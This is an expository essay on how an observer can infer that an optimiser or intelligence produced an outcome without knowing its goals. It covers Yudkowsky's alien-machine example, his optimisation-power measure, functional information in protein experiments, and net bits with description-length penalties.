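# Recognising an intelligence without knowing its goals

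## The alien machine and the question it raises

Recognising an intelligence without knowing its goals is a problem in the theory of inference. Someone who finds a corkscrew on a beach knows at once that a person made it, partly because they know what corkscrews are for. The problem is how an observer without that kind of knowledge can decide whether something produced an object or a series of events on purpose. Philosophers and statisticians have long worked on parts of this problem. The version discussed here comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, who set it out in blog posts in the autumn of 2008.

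In a post of 7 November 2008, Yudkowsky imagines a visitor to an alien planet who finds what looks like a highly sophisticated machine of gleaming chrome. Large electrical currents run through its cables, which turn out to be made of a superconductor (a material that carries current without resistance). The material works at high temperature, carries a heavy current and is flexible. Dozens of gears spin fast and mesh perfectly. The visitor cannot even guess what the machine does, but concludes that an alien intelligence made it. Yudkowsky expects his readers to feel that this conclusion is obviously right.

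Yudkowsky (2008) had tried a shorter version eight weeks earlier in *Optimization*, in which someone comes across alien machinery in space. That version mentions only the cables. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article on an explanatory wiki, later retold the example with a structure of giant metal pipes instead of the chrome, and its visitor considers whether the structure could be a natural mineral formation.

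The conclusion is awkward for Yudkowsky because he defines intelligence, roughly, as the ability to hit narrow targets in a large space of possibilities. His *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) quotes similar definitions from other AI researchers. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's is about achieving goals in many environments, and Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum's is about quickly finding an adequate solution in what looks like an immense search space. All of these mention a goal or a solution. But an arrow stuck in a barn door is evidence of good archery only if we know where the archer was aiming, and the visitor doesn't know what the machine was meant to do. Either the visitor's conclusion is unjustified, or the definition is wrong, or the visitor knows more about the target than it seems.

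Yudkowsky argues that the visitor can't simply recognise a machine on sight, with no idea of a target, because a concept needs a boundary. If, for all the visitor knows, a clump of dirt or a volume of air would have been just as good a design, the visitor has no reason to call the chrome a machine and not a passing rainstorm. Some readers of the post suggested instead that the visitor only notices that the object resembles things humans make and differs from things that occur naturally on Earth. That may well explain why a human visitor would feel so sure, but it leaves open why the resemblance should count as evidence on a planet where no human has ever built anything and the geology may be quite different.

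### Three questions in one verdict

"An alien intelligence made this" combines three separate questions. Was there an optimiser? Was it intelligent? What did it want? An optimiser here is anything that reliably brings about outcomes from a small part of the space of possible outcomes.

Whether an optimiser shaped an object, what it favoured, and whether it was intelligent are separate questions. A biologist is certain that natural selection, an optimiser, shaped the falcon's wing, and can say that it favoured falcons that left more offspring, but denies that it was intelligent. An archaeologist with a carved bone plate may be certain that an intelligent being carved it and have no idea why. The archaeologist has an advantage over the visitor, though, in knowing that the carver was human and wanted the sorts of things that humans want.

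Yudkowsky moves between the two questions. He first has the visitor recognise the product of an alien intelligence, and a few paragraphs later asks why it is a good hypothesis that intelligence "or any other optimization process" helped shape what the visitor sees. Gears and cables most directly support the weaker claim, that some optimization process was involved. Concluding that the process was intelligent takes a further argument, because natural selection also produces intricate working parts, which is the standard reply to the watchmaker argument for God.

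The visitor is inferring that the machine's makers are optimisers. The machine itself may not be one, just as a parked car is the result of a great deal of optimisation but isn't an optimiser.

### The basic concepts

Suppose a tenant can choose from eight flats. The flats are the outcome space, the set of possible outcomes. The tenant's ranking of them from worst to best is a preference ordering. Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation uses only this ranking, so it does not matter how much more the tenant likes the best flat than the next one.

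Improbability is easiest to handle in bits, because bits add when independent probabilities multiply. An event of probability p has an improbability of −log₂ p bits, so calling a fair coin toss correctly is worth one bit, calling two in a row is worth two, and a one-in-a-million event is worth about 20. If the tenant gets the second-best flat, two of the eight flats are at least that good, so a random pick would do as well with probability 2/8 and the result is worth two bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses the same example to explain Yudkowsky's measure.

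A terminal goal is an end, wanted for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means, wanted only because it helps to reach something else. In Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), someone who wants chocolate pockets their car keys to drive to the supermarket. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, so the person no longer needs the keys and phones for a chocolate pizza. Having the keys was an instrumental goal, and it lapsed when it stopped helping. Eating chocolate was the terminal goal, and the news did not change it. Instrumental goals depend on how the world works as well as on who has them, so people with different terminal goals may both need car keys.

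A thermostat is an optimiser because it keeps a room near 20°C, through cold nights and crowded parties, when the room could otherwise have reached a wide range of temperatures. Few people would call it intelligent. Yudkowsky treats intelligence as narrower than optimisation, defining it in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) as "efficient cross-domain optimization". A thermostat isn't cross-domain, since it can only heat. Neither are bees, which build only hives, or beavers, which build only dams, whereas a person who has watched both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Natural selection works in a great many domains but is inefficient. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky proposes dividing the optimisation achieved by the resources used. Natural selection does badly by this measure compared with human engineers, because it needed millions of species and billions of years.

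The last concept is the likelihood ratio, the part of Bayes' rule that measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. Suppose someone comes home and sees a light in the kitchen window. The probability that the light is on is 0.8 if the flatmate is in and 0.1 if the flatmate is out, because people sometimes forget to turn it off. The likelihood ratio is therefore 8. If the odds that the flatmate was in were 1 to 4 beforehand, seeing the light multiplies them by 8, making them 2 to 1. In bits, the starting odds are −2 and the evidence adds 3, for a total of 1.

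For the alien machine, one half of the ratio is the probability that such a thing would exist if there had been no optimiser and only geology, weather and the like. That is presumably tiny. But a tiny number here proves nothing alone. Any particular heap of gravel, stone for stone, is also fantastically improbable given geology, and nobody infers a gravel designer, because a designer would have been no more likely to produce exactly that heap. So the visitor also needs the other half, the probability of the machine given that there was an optimiser, and this depends on what the optimiser might have wanted:

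P(machine | optimiser) = Σ P(g) × P(machine | optimiser with goal g)

where the sum runs over the possible goals g. The visitor can work with this sum without knowing which goal is the right one. What the visitor cannot do without is some set of probabilities P(g), a goal prior, to put into it. I.J. Good-style exact numbers are out of reach for aliens, of course, but the formula does locate the puzzle: it is a puzzle about what the visitor may assume about goals before seeing any evidence of them.

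### Kasparov and the drive to the airport

The problem is much simpler when the observer knows the goal, a case Yudkowsky had covered two weeks earlier in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He is a weak chess player, and asks what he means by believing that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, is a better player than an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". The belief affects his prediction of how their game will end but not his predictions of their individual moves, because for either player he can only predict the best move he can find himself. He puts most of his probability on final positions in which Kasparov has won, and less on draws and wins for Mr. G. Kasparov's winning positions form an enormous and vague class, but a vast number of possible final positions lie outside it, and any one of them would count against his belief. The stronger he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he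 puts on wins for Kasparov.

In his other example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he does not know. At each junction he cannot predict whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight on, but he is confident that it will reach the airport, and he is relying on it to catch a flight. He would be just as confident if the friend lived on the other side of town and every turn were different.

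The airport prediction is odd because it covers the outcome but not the stages in between, and it doesn't require knowing the starting point. An astronomer predicting where the planets will be must start from where they are now and work forward step by step. Some simple systems allow a shortcut (a coin that somebody turns over every minute will show the same face after a hundred minutes), but that shortcut works just as well for every minute in between. The airport prediction does require knowing three facts about the friend: he wants his passenger to make the flight, he can plan a route, and he knows the city well enough.

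*Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), posted the day before, gives an example which suggests that this is more than ignorance about the moves. Suppose Yudkowsky writes down, for any chess position, his probabilities for Kasparov's next move, and a computer then plays by drawing moves at random with those probabilities. On every turn his forecast for the computer is exactly his forecast for Kasparov, but he expects to beat the computer easily and lose badly to Kasparov. A move that he thought very unlikely is good news when the computer makes it, since it is probably a blunder, and bad news when Kasparov makes it, since Kasparov has probably seen something. These expectations are consistent because Yudkowsky cannot work out in his head what his move-by-move probabilities imply for a whole game. He expects different results because he knows that Kasparov is choosing moves in order to win.

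A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* objected that everybody knows a pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom, even though nobody can follow its path off all the bumpers, and that this doesn't make gravity intelligent. The best reply in the thread was that we can predict where the pinball ends up without attributing aims to it. The chances of it bouncing left or right at each bumper are enough to work out that it reaches the bottom, whereas the corresponding chances for each of Kasparov's moves were not enough to tell Yudkowsky who would win. I think the reply succeeds for an observer with Yudkowsky's abilities, though perhaps not for one with unlimited computing power. Another commenter denied that there was anything remarkable to explain, since every control system behaves like this. Anybody can say how warm a thermostat will keep a room next week without knowing when it will switch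 the heating on. That seems right, and it explains why the predictions work. The outcome stays the same because the system picks whatever action will produce it in the circumstances.

In all these cases the observer knew the target from the start. Without it, little of the method is left. Someone who has never heard of chess and looks at the final position of Kasparov's game sees carved pieces on a board. They cannot sort the possible positions into wins and losses, so they have no class of outcomes on which to concentrate probability. The visitor has the same problem and must also reason from a result back to its makers, whereas Yudkowsky, in the passenger seat, reasoned from a driver he trusted to a result.

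Yudkowsky answers that the visitor does not have to guess any particular goal, but must expect some order in the aliens' goals, for instance that they do not change at random from one moment and place to the next. Without that expectation, desk dust would be as likely a product of alien design as the machine.

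## Measuring how narrow a target was hit

An observer who knows what an optimiser was aiming at can put a number on how well it did. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky gets this number from a preference ordering and a baseline. The baseline gives the probability that each outcome would have had if no optimiser had been at work. He collects all the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that occurred, and this set is the target. The optimisation power of an outcome x is the improbability of the target, in bits:

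OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

where P is the probability under the baseline.

The tenant's second-best flat scored 2 bits because the target contained two of eight equally likely flats. The target includes the best flat, even though the tenant didn't get it, because the score measures how hard it would be to do at least this well by luck. The best flat would score 3 bits, and the worst would score 0 because every flat is at least as good as the worst one.

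*How to measure optimisation power*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a one-in-a-million solution a score of 19.9 bits. Using logarithms keeps the numbers manageable when the odds are much longer. Yudkowsky points out, for example, that someone shuffling the letters of a book would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

A score of one or two bits means very little. A tenant who picked a flat at random would score about 1.1 bits on average, because lucky picks raise the average and no pick can score below zero.

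### How the baseline changes the number

The eight flats were equally likely only by assumption. Suppose that a tenant who made no effort to choose would get whichever flat fell vacant first. People may hardly ever move out of the two best flats, or students may live in them and leave every summer. The second-best flat then has a different score in each case:

| Which flats fall vacant first | Probability of the best | Probability of the second-best | Probability of the target | Optimisation power |
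| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All eight equally often | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| The two best very rarely | 1/64 | 1/64 | 1/32 | 5 bits |
| The two best very often | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 bit |

The tenant, the ranking and the flat are the same in every row.

Counting outcomes as if they were equally likely can give absurd results. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined a ranking of outcomes with "the laws of physics continue unbroken" at the top and a vast number of ways of breaking them underneath. Anyone with those preferences would appear to be a superb optimiser because the laws of physics hold. The problem disappears if the baseline gives the impossible outcomes a probability of zero.

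Even a sensible baseline depends on what the observer wants to explain. Yudkowsky's example in *Optimization* is a Toyota Corolla, which contains very roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Compared with random arrangements of those atoms, any working vehicle is extremely improbable, even a wooden wagon. He also considers shuffling only the parts of the air conditioner. Nearly all the results would still be recognisable as cars, but without working air conditioning, so a score on this baseline would reflect the design of the air conditioner but not that of the engine.

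The baseline also depends on what the observer finds easy. People tend to treat an obvious solution as likely and give little credit for it, even if a chimpanzee would find it very hard. Yudkowsky thinks this is one reason people say AI has made no progress. They start from what any person could do, so a program that falls short of that seems to have achieved nothing. He proposes separating this sense of impressiveness from optimisation power, because impressiveness depends on many details of how humans search. For example, the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue did their work once, so they may feel that all its games together are no more impressive than the program, even though the computer has to find good moves afresh in every game.

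Commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued at length about whether a measure of this kind describes the world or only the observer. One objected that someone who wrote an optimising program knows where it will end up, so its success is no surprise and it would seem to stop being an optimiser. The reply was that what matters is how surprised an observer would be by the outcome if they assumed no optimiser was present. If a room has a 1/2048 probability of being tidy without a tidying robot, and the robot tidies it, the score is 11 bits, however sure its owner was that it would succeed. Greater confidence that the room would otherwise have stayed untidy raises the score.

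Another commenter was unconvinced, because somebody still has to say what would have happened otherwise. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a baseline can reflect this only if the observer already knows how likely tacos are in each place. The commenter called finding the right default distribution "the entire problem, basically". The robot's defender gave a practical answer for the room, which is to set up the same mess twice and leave the robot out the second time. The visitor to the alien planet has no identical planet without aliens to compare it with, so the visitor must estimate what nature alone would produce there.

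### A case where the fraction was measured

Biochemists arrived at the same formula while looking for a way to measure the complexity of molecules. In 2003, Jack Szostak, who studies the origin of life, proposed measuring it by how rare a molecule's abilities are among molecules of its kind. Hazen and colleagues develop the idea in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (2007). They choose a function, such as binding to a particular molecule, and grade every possible configuration by how well it performs that function. The functional information of a configuration is minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of all configurations that do at least as well. The grade takes the place of the preference ordering. The baseline gives every configuration the same probability, though Hazen and colleagues note that the formula extends to unequal probabilities.

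Their simplest example is a ten-letter message meant to bring the fire brigade to a house on the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. FIREONMAIN would work, and so might some misspellings. They guess that about 1,000 of the 26¹⁰ possible sequences would get a quick response to roughly the right place, which makes the functional information about 37 bits. They give 36, but the difference is small given how rough the estimate of 1,000 is.

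For most systems the fraction is hard to find, because it requires a list of all the configurations and a grade for each. The letter sequences are easy to list, but testing them all on fire brigades would be much harder. Chemists can measure how well any one strand of RNA, a molecule related to DNA, binds its target, but they can't test one by one the 10¹⁴ or so random strands that some experiments use. The fraction is easier to estimate for computer programs. Hazen and colleagues generated millions of random programs in Avida, a platform for simulating evolution, and checked what each could do. Among programs roughly a hundred instructions long, about one in a thousand, equivalent to about 10 bits, could carry out at least one logical or arithmetical operation.

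An experiment on proteins gives a larger number from real chemistry. Keefe and Szostak (2001, *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*) made 6 × 10¹² proteins, each a chain of 80 amino acids in random order, and looked for any that bound to ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. They attached each protein to the strand of RNA that encoded it, so they could copy and read any they found. They kept the proteins that stuck to ATP, copied them and repeated the process. They found four new ATP-binding proteins, apparently unrelated to each other or to any known biological protein.

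Brem (2001), in *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins*, reports Keefe and Szostak's estimate that about one in 10¹¹ random proteins of this length would have a given biological activity, which is 36.5 bits. Brem cautions that the proteins from the first eight rounds of selection seem to have used their attached RNA to help them bind, so 10¹¹ proteins without RNA might not contain even one that works. A later paper, *A methodology for calculating the rarity of diverse proteins*, gives the result of the same experiment as roughly one in 10¹², or 39.9 bits. A tenfold error in the fraction changes the score by only 3.3 bits, so the score is not very sensitive to errors in the estimate.

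The choice of function matters more. The same later paper cites a 2019 experiment by Knopp and colleagues in which about one in 10⁸ random chains of 50 amino acids lodged in cell membranes and blocked the uptake of an antibiotic, which corresponds to 26.6 bits. At the other extreme, there are 20⁸⁰ possible sequences of 80 amino acids, so requiring one exact sequence would take about 346 bits, most of which would have nothing to do with ATP.

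The protein experiment avoids both of the visitor's difficulties. Keefe and Szostak made their own baseline, a library of random proteins, and decided to look for ATP binding before they knew what the library contained.

### Trials, time and resources

The formula has no term for the effort behind a result. A commenter on *Optimization* complained that the "best" algorithm would then usually be exhaustive search, which tries every possibility. Such a search always finds the top outcome if it runs to the end, but it needs no intelligence.

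In the discussion under *How to measure optimisation power*, the reply was that Yudkowsky scores the outcome a system actually achieves, so limits on time and memory already count. Suppose somebody will smash an AI in a year unless it produces something. If it spends the year on an exhaustive search that would take a billion years, it achieves nothing and scores nothing. The critic largely accepted this, but added that ten minutes of exhaustive search and ten years of it would get different scores, so it makes no sense to speak of a single score for exhaustive search. That is true, and the other side reasonably answered that the score belongs to a particular system, including its hardware and power supply, and not to an algorithm on its own.

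Another comment in that discussion, which is harder to answer, compares two machines. The first does subtraction. Given x and z, it finds the y for which x + y = z. The second is given a logical formula and finds true or false values for its variables that give the formula a chosen value. Nobody knows a method that solves this second problem quickly in every case. The two problems can be set up so that a random guess has the same chance of solving either. The machines then have the same optimisation power, even though a pocket calculator can do the work of the first and the second would be enormously more useful.

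Yudkowsky had replied to a similar complaint under *Measuring Optimization Power*, where a reader thought that finding the highest of many hills should count for more than climbing a single hill. He answered that difficulty depends on who is searching. A landscape that is hard for natural selection may be easy for a human, and a much greater mind might see chess as a pointless exercise that a simple program can solve. Programmers had recently written a program that plays provably correct checkers. If difficulty were part of the definition, he said, playing checkers would now seem to require no optimisation power at all. He preferred to leave effort out and develop a separate, more complicated notion of impressiveness.

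This is a good defence of the formula as a measure of results, but the formula still can't distinguish clever optimisers from laborious ones. That may not matter much for deciding whether the alien machine had a maker, since a maker who tried every possible arrangement of gears would still be a maker, but it matters a great deal for deciding whether the maker was intelligent. Yudkowsky's remedy is to divide by the resources used, which a visitor who finds the finished machine can't do without knowing how many prototypes the aliens threw away.

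The number of trials also affects whether a result needs an optimiser to explain it. If one random protein in 10¹¹ binds ATP, a library of 6 × 10¹² should contain about 60 that do. It would be a 36.5-bit surprise if a single protein drawn at random from the library bound ATP, but the library as a whole would be expected to contain at least one that does. The chemists still had to use selection to isolate it. A baseline for the alien machine would likewise have to allow for every place on the planet where something machine-like could have formed by accident, and arguably for the other planets that the visitor searched first.

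### Rankings and utilities

The formula uses only a ranking of outcomes, so it ignores how much better one outcome is than another. *How to measure optimisation power* gives the example of an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and says that such an AI "is not one to fear". Two commenters attributed this to the problem rather than to a flaw in the measure. If half of all solutions to a problem are worth at least 0.99 out of 1, one bit is enough to get one of them, and a hundred more bits can add at most 0.01.

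*Towards Measures of Optimisation* raises the same worry with three outcomes. Getting the second-best outcome seems a greater achievement if it is nearly as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. To express this, an observer needs a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. But the zero and the unit of a utility function are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, so a good measure should not change when somebody rescales the utilities, though such a measure is hard to construct.

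The post's own proposal takes the baseline's average utility minus the utility of the worst outcome, finds the share of this excess that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, and converts that share into bits. Rescaling utility doesn't change the share, but adding an imaginary catastrophe to the list of outcomes does, even if it has no chance of happening, because it becomes the new worst outcome. Taken literally, the proposal also fails in the three-outcome case. The worst outcome contributes nothing to the excess, so the best and second-best together account for all of it, and getting the second-best scores zero bits however good it is.

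The post also examines an approach by John Wentworth, who turns a utility function into a probability distribution. Each extra unit of utility doubles an outcome's probability, before the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. Maximising expected utility is then exactly equivalent to minimising the average number of bits needed to describe the outcome in a code based on that distribution. But each bit corresponds to one unit of utility, so doubling all the utilities doubles the number of bits without changing the agent's preferences. A commenter suggested instead counting how many standard deviations the result lies above the average utility under the baseline. Rescaling the utilities doesn't affect this measure, but it needs a baseline with a well-defined spread of utilities, and the commenter recommended it mainly for weak optimisers.

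Sometimes an observer does need a utility function. Suppose an agent ranks five outcomes from A, the worst, to E, the best, and must choose between two gambles. One gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D. The other gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. The observer can't tell from the ranking alone which gamble is better, and so can't judge how well the agent chose. Yudkowsky accepts this and says that judging a plan with uncertain results requires utilities as well as a probability for each result. He warns that an observer who judges the plan by their own probabilities may underrate an agent who knows more than they do. The main sign of this would be that the agent's plans keep turning out better than the observer expected.

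None of these alternatives would help someone who doesn't know the goal. They all depend on knowing how much the optimiser values each outcome, which is more than Yudkowsky's formula requires.

### Optimisation power as evidence

Yudkowsky says his measure "plugs directly into Bayesian updating", since it shows how surprising an outcome would be if there were no optimiser. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* replied that this repeats the mistake people make with p-values. A p-value is the probability, if there is no real effect, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Optimisation power is the logarithm of such a tail probability. Bayes' rule instead requires the probability of the actual outcome, both with and without an optimiser.

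The commenter's example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose we know that any optimiser in the area would exert at least 100 bits, and we observe an outcome worth 10 bits. This is conclusive evidence against an optimiser, because an optimiser would never have stopped at 10 bits, even though an outcome at least that good had a probability of only 1/1024 without one. Similarly, if we know that the only other person in a building is a chess grandmaster, and we find a game that a mediocre player has narrowly won, we should conclude that the grandmaster didn't play it.

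The commenter allowed that the measure might work if an optimiser were equally likely to exert any number of bits. This requires an upper limit, so suppose the number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 200. The chance of a score between 10 and 11 is then 1/200 with an optimiser and, if there are very many finely graded outcomes, 1/2048 without one. The likelihood ratio is about 10, which gives 3.4 bits of evidence for an optimiser instead of 10. A score between 100 and 101 would give about 93 bits of evidence, so the correction hardly matters for large scores. A score below 1 would be evidence against an optimiser, by 100 to 1. On these assumptions, the evidence starts to favour an optimiser at about 7 bits.

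The objection is therefore correct, but how much it matters depends on what the observer expects of optimisers. It does little to weaken the inference about the alien machine if the machine scores hundreds or thousands of bits and the aliens could plausibly have been that capable. It matters more for crude objects, such as a chipped stone that might be a tool, because the score is low and the observer has to consider how often a toolmaker would make something so poor.

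### The ordering itself

All these calculations start with a ranking of outcomes. If the tenant's tastes were exactly reversed, the same flat would be the second-worst of the eight, seven flats would be at least as good, and the score would drop from 2 bits to 0.19 bits.

Yudkowsky gives a physical example of the same dependence. A switch will decide whether the world is saved or destroyed, and nobody knows which way it is set until someone forces it into the safe position. This removes one bit of uncertainty from the switch, but by the second law of thermodynamics at least one bit of entropy, or disorder, must go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat that flies off into space. The total disorder of the universe has not gone down. The action counts as an improvement only because people care about the switch and don't care about the photon. Yudkowsky argues that the second law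 would make it impossible to optimise anything for someone who cared equally about every detail of the universe.

The ranking doesn't have to reflect anyone's preferences. Hazen and colleagues suggest applying functional information to sand by ranking the possible arrangements of grains according to how much energy they dissipate from flowing wind or water. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, a later paper on functional information, ranks patterns of dunes by how strong a disturbance they can withstand. Both rankings can give a particular dune a substantial number of bits, although no one designed it.

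The biochemists could say what they were ranking by before they looked. The visitor has found a machine but has no ranking of machines. The visitor could make up a ranking afterwards that gives the machine an enormous score, but could do the same for a heap of gravel.

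## The cost of naming a target after seeing the outcome

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky himself raises a difficulty with treating optimisation power as evidence. Suppose that someone tosses a coin 30 times and gets

HTTHTHHHTT HTTTHHTHHT THHTHTTTTH

Any string of 30 coin flips scores 30 bits if we imagine, after seeing it, a mind that ranked it above all others. That mind's target is one string among 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. If the coin had produced a different string, we could have imagined a mind that preferred that one, and the score would have been the same.

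The same trick works on a rock. If we rank every possible arrangement of the rock's atoms and put the actual one at the top, the rock counts as a perfect optimiser by that ranking. Vanessa Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes the same problem for behaviour. An agent's policy is the complete rule for what it does in every situation. For any policy, there is a utility function that rewards following exactly that policy, so the agent gets a perfect score whatever it believes about the world. A rock, whose policy is to lie still, also gets a perfect score. Kosoy reports that Armstrong and Mindermann used this kind of reasoning to argue that nobody can attribute a utility function to an agent from its behaviour alone, but she disagrees.

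*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) defines a variable in a causal model as goal-directed, relative to a particular utility function, to the extent that we can predict the variable well by supposing that it optimises that function. This works if somebody supplies the function, but an observer who may choose any function after watching will find one that fits even a rock's behaviour.

An old statistical version of this puzzle appears in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*. Every sequence of n fair tosses has probability 2^−n, so improbability alone can't be why a long run of heads makes us doubt the coin. The usual solution is to fix a test beforehand, which the visitor to the alien planet did not do before landing. One such test rejects fairness if the number of heads is too far from half, with the cut-off set so that it rejects at most 2^(n−m)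 of the 2^n possible strings. With 30 tosses and m = 10, the test rejects fairness when at least 25 tosses land the same way, which happens with a fair coin about once in 3,100 attempts.

### When every goal is equally likely

If we try to be neutral about an unknown agent's goals in the obvious way, by giving every preference ordering the same probability, no observation can make the agent more or less likely to exist. Suppose there are N possible outcomes, all equally likely under the baseline, and the agent always gets its favourite. Each outcome comes top in (N−1)! of the N! orderings, so the agent produces it with probability (N−1)!/N! = 1/N, the same as under the baseline. The likelihood ratio is therefore always 1. For example, a tenant with unknown tastes who always gets their favourite of eight flats is as likely to end up in any one of them as a tenant who draws lots.

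The result does not depend on the agent's competence. Let s_k be the probability that it gets its k-th favourite outcome. Any particular outcome is k-th in a fraction 1/N of the orderings, so the agent produces it with probability

(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N)/N = 1/N.

An agent that always gets its least preferred outcome therefore looks the same as one that always gets its most preferred outcome, and both look the same as the baseline.

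This is why Yudkowsky says the visitor must expect some order in the aliens' goals. If an agent's goals were as random as the snow on a television screen, he writes, its acts would be too. He does not claim that all aliens want some particular thing, or that minds never change their goals.

If the baseline is uneven, let m(o) be the baseline probability of outcome o. The agent still produces o with probability 1/N, so the likelihood ratio is 1/(N m(o)), and an outcome with a baseline probability below 1/N now favours the agent. Suppose an eight-sided die is loaded so that it shows 8 half the time and each of the other seven faces with probability 1/14. The rival hypothesis is an agent with an unknown favourite face that can make the die land on it. If the die shows 8, the ratio is (1/8)/(1/2) = 1/4, or 2 bits against the agent. Any other face gives a ratio of (1/8)/(1/14) = 1.75, or 0.81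 bits in favour.

This is evidence against the loaded die, but it favours a fair die as much as it favours the agent, because a fair die would also produce each face with probability 1/8. Suppose the agent picks a new favourite at random before every roll. The evidence against the loaded die then grows by 0.46 bits a roll on average, reaching about 9 bits after 20 rolls, but none of it favours the agent over a fair die. It is evidence of a departure from the baseline but not of skill, and a visitor who had merely misjudged how often a certain mineral forms on the planet would collect the same kind of evidence.

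### Charging for the description

An observer who hopes to detect agents must therefore treat some goals as likelier than others from the start. Yudkowsky's answer to the coin puzzle is that a message stating what a mind wants, and how powerful it is, should shorten the description of events by more than its own length. An observer can apply this to later events as well, but a single outcome is enough to show how the charge works. The observer gains the optimisation power of the outcome and pays the description length of the target. The difference is the net bits:

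net bits = −log₂ P(T) − L(T)

where P(T) is the baseline probability of the target T and L(T) is its description length.

A toy language illustrates how many bits it takes to name a target. The observer fixes the language before anyone tosses the coin. If a description starts with 1, the next four bits specify a target from a list of sixteen, which includes "all heads", "at least 26 heads" and "exactly 15 heads". If it starts with 0, the next 30 bits give one particular string.

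| Target | Optimisation power | Description length | Net bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All heads | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| At least 26 heads | 15.0 | 5 | 10.0 |
| Exactly 15 heads | 2.8 | 5 | −2.2 |
| The patternless string above | 30 | 31 | −1 |

"Exactly 15 heads" is easy to describe, but a fair coin produces it about one time in seven. The patternless string is as rare as "all heads", but describing it takes enough bits to cancel out its improbability. The rock has both problems. "Being a rock" is a short description, but geology produces rocks all the time. "Having exactly these atoms in exactly these places" is extremely improbable, but the description is long enough to roughly cancel that out.

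A short proof shows that these prices are high enough to stop an observer from finding targets everywhere. It needs a language in which no description is the beginning of another, so that a reader always knows where a description ends. The toy language qualifies, because the first bit settles the length. Now feed the reader random bits from a fair coin. A description of L bits comes up at the start with probability 2^−L, and two different descriptions can't both come up there. The probabilities therefore add up to at most 1:

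Σ 2^−L(T) ≤ 1

where the sum runs over all the targets in the language. This is the Kraft inequality. In the toy language the sum is 16/2⁵ + 2³⁰/2³¹, which is exactly 1.

A target T yields d or more net bits if P(T) ≤ 2^−d × 2^−L(T). The chance that the outcome falls in at least one such target is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. So

P(some target yields d or more net bits) ≤ 2^−d × Σ 2^−L(T) ≤ 2^−d.

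The chance that 30 fair tosses yield 25 net bits for any target in the language is at most one in 34 million. This bound holds even if the observer looks through every target after seeing the tosses, because the sum already covers them all. The observer can also describe only a ranking, such as "the more heads the better", and let the outcome set the cut-off. For any one ranking, the baseline probability of scoring k bits or more is at most 2^−k, so the same proof works with no penalty for choosing the cut-off afterwards.

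Keefe and Szostak chose their target, ATP binding, in advance, so their score needs no deduction. A chemist who instead tested a single random protein against a thousand molecules, then announced the one it stuck to, would have to subtract about 10 bits for picking one molecule from a thousand. A score of 36.5 bits would fall to 26.5.

### Net bits as evidence

Optimisation power was open to the objection that Bayes' rule needs the probability of the actual outcome and not of everything at least as good. Net bits largely avoid it. Let the goal prior give each target T a probability of 2^−L(T), so that short descriptions are likelier. Suppose that the agent always hits its target and does not care where in the target it lands, so that the outcomes within T keep their baseline proportions. An agent with target T then produces outcome o with probability m(o)/P(T). Multiplying by the prior and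 dividing by m(o) gives

2^−L(T) / P(T)

which is 2 to the power of the net bits. Other targets that contain o can only add to this. The net bits are therefore a minimum for the evidence that o provides for an agent with some goal or other, compared with the baseline. If the agent hits its target only half the time, the minimum falls by one bit.

Someone might start out thinking the odds were a million to one against anybody controlling the coin. After 30 heads, they would put the odds at about 34 to 1 in favour, if a fair coin were the only alternative. But the coin could also have two heads, and the net bits are not evidence against that.

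Oesterheld (2016) needs a goal prior for a different purpose. He wants to define preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences, for agents that are part of the physical world. He extracts their utility functions using Bayes' theorem, which requires a probability for each utility function before observing the agent.

Mathematicians who study randomness use nearly the same quantity as net bits. For an outcome ω and a chance hypothesis μ, they take −log μ(ω) − K(ω), where K(ω) is the length of the shortest program that prints ω. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) describes this deficiency of randomness as the "extent of justified suspicion" against μ. If a bet at fair odds would have paid more than 2^m times the stake on the outcome, and the bet takes fewer than m/2 bits to describe, at least m/2 bits of suspicion remain, apart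 from a constant that includes the bits needed to describe μ. A gambler who needs all m bits to describe the bet may well have chosen it after seeing the outcome.

The theory also defines "patternless" precisely. According to *Algorithmic Chaos*, a string with a small deficiency has every simply describable property that nearly all strings have, so it has no property that is both easy to describe and rare. *An Algorithmic Information Theory Critique of Statistical Arguments for Intelligent Design* (2009) proposes replacing William Dembski's procedure for detecting design with a test of this kind.

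*Algorithmic tests and randomness with respect to a class of measures* (2011) distinguishes two guarantees for a measure of deficiency. The weaker guarantee is that, under the chance hypothesis, a deficiency above n has probability at most 2^−n. The stronger one, which implies the weaker, is that 2 to the power of the deficiency averages at most 1 under the same hypothesis. The likelihood ratio for an agent with an unknown goal meets the stronger condition, because its average under the chance hypothesis is the sum of the probabilities that the agent hypothesis gives to all the outcomes, which is at most 1.

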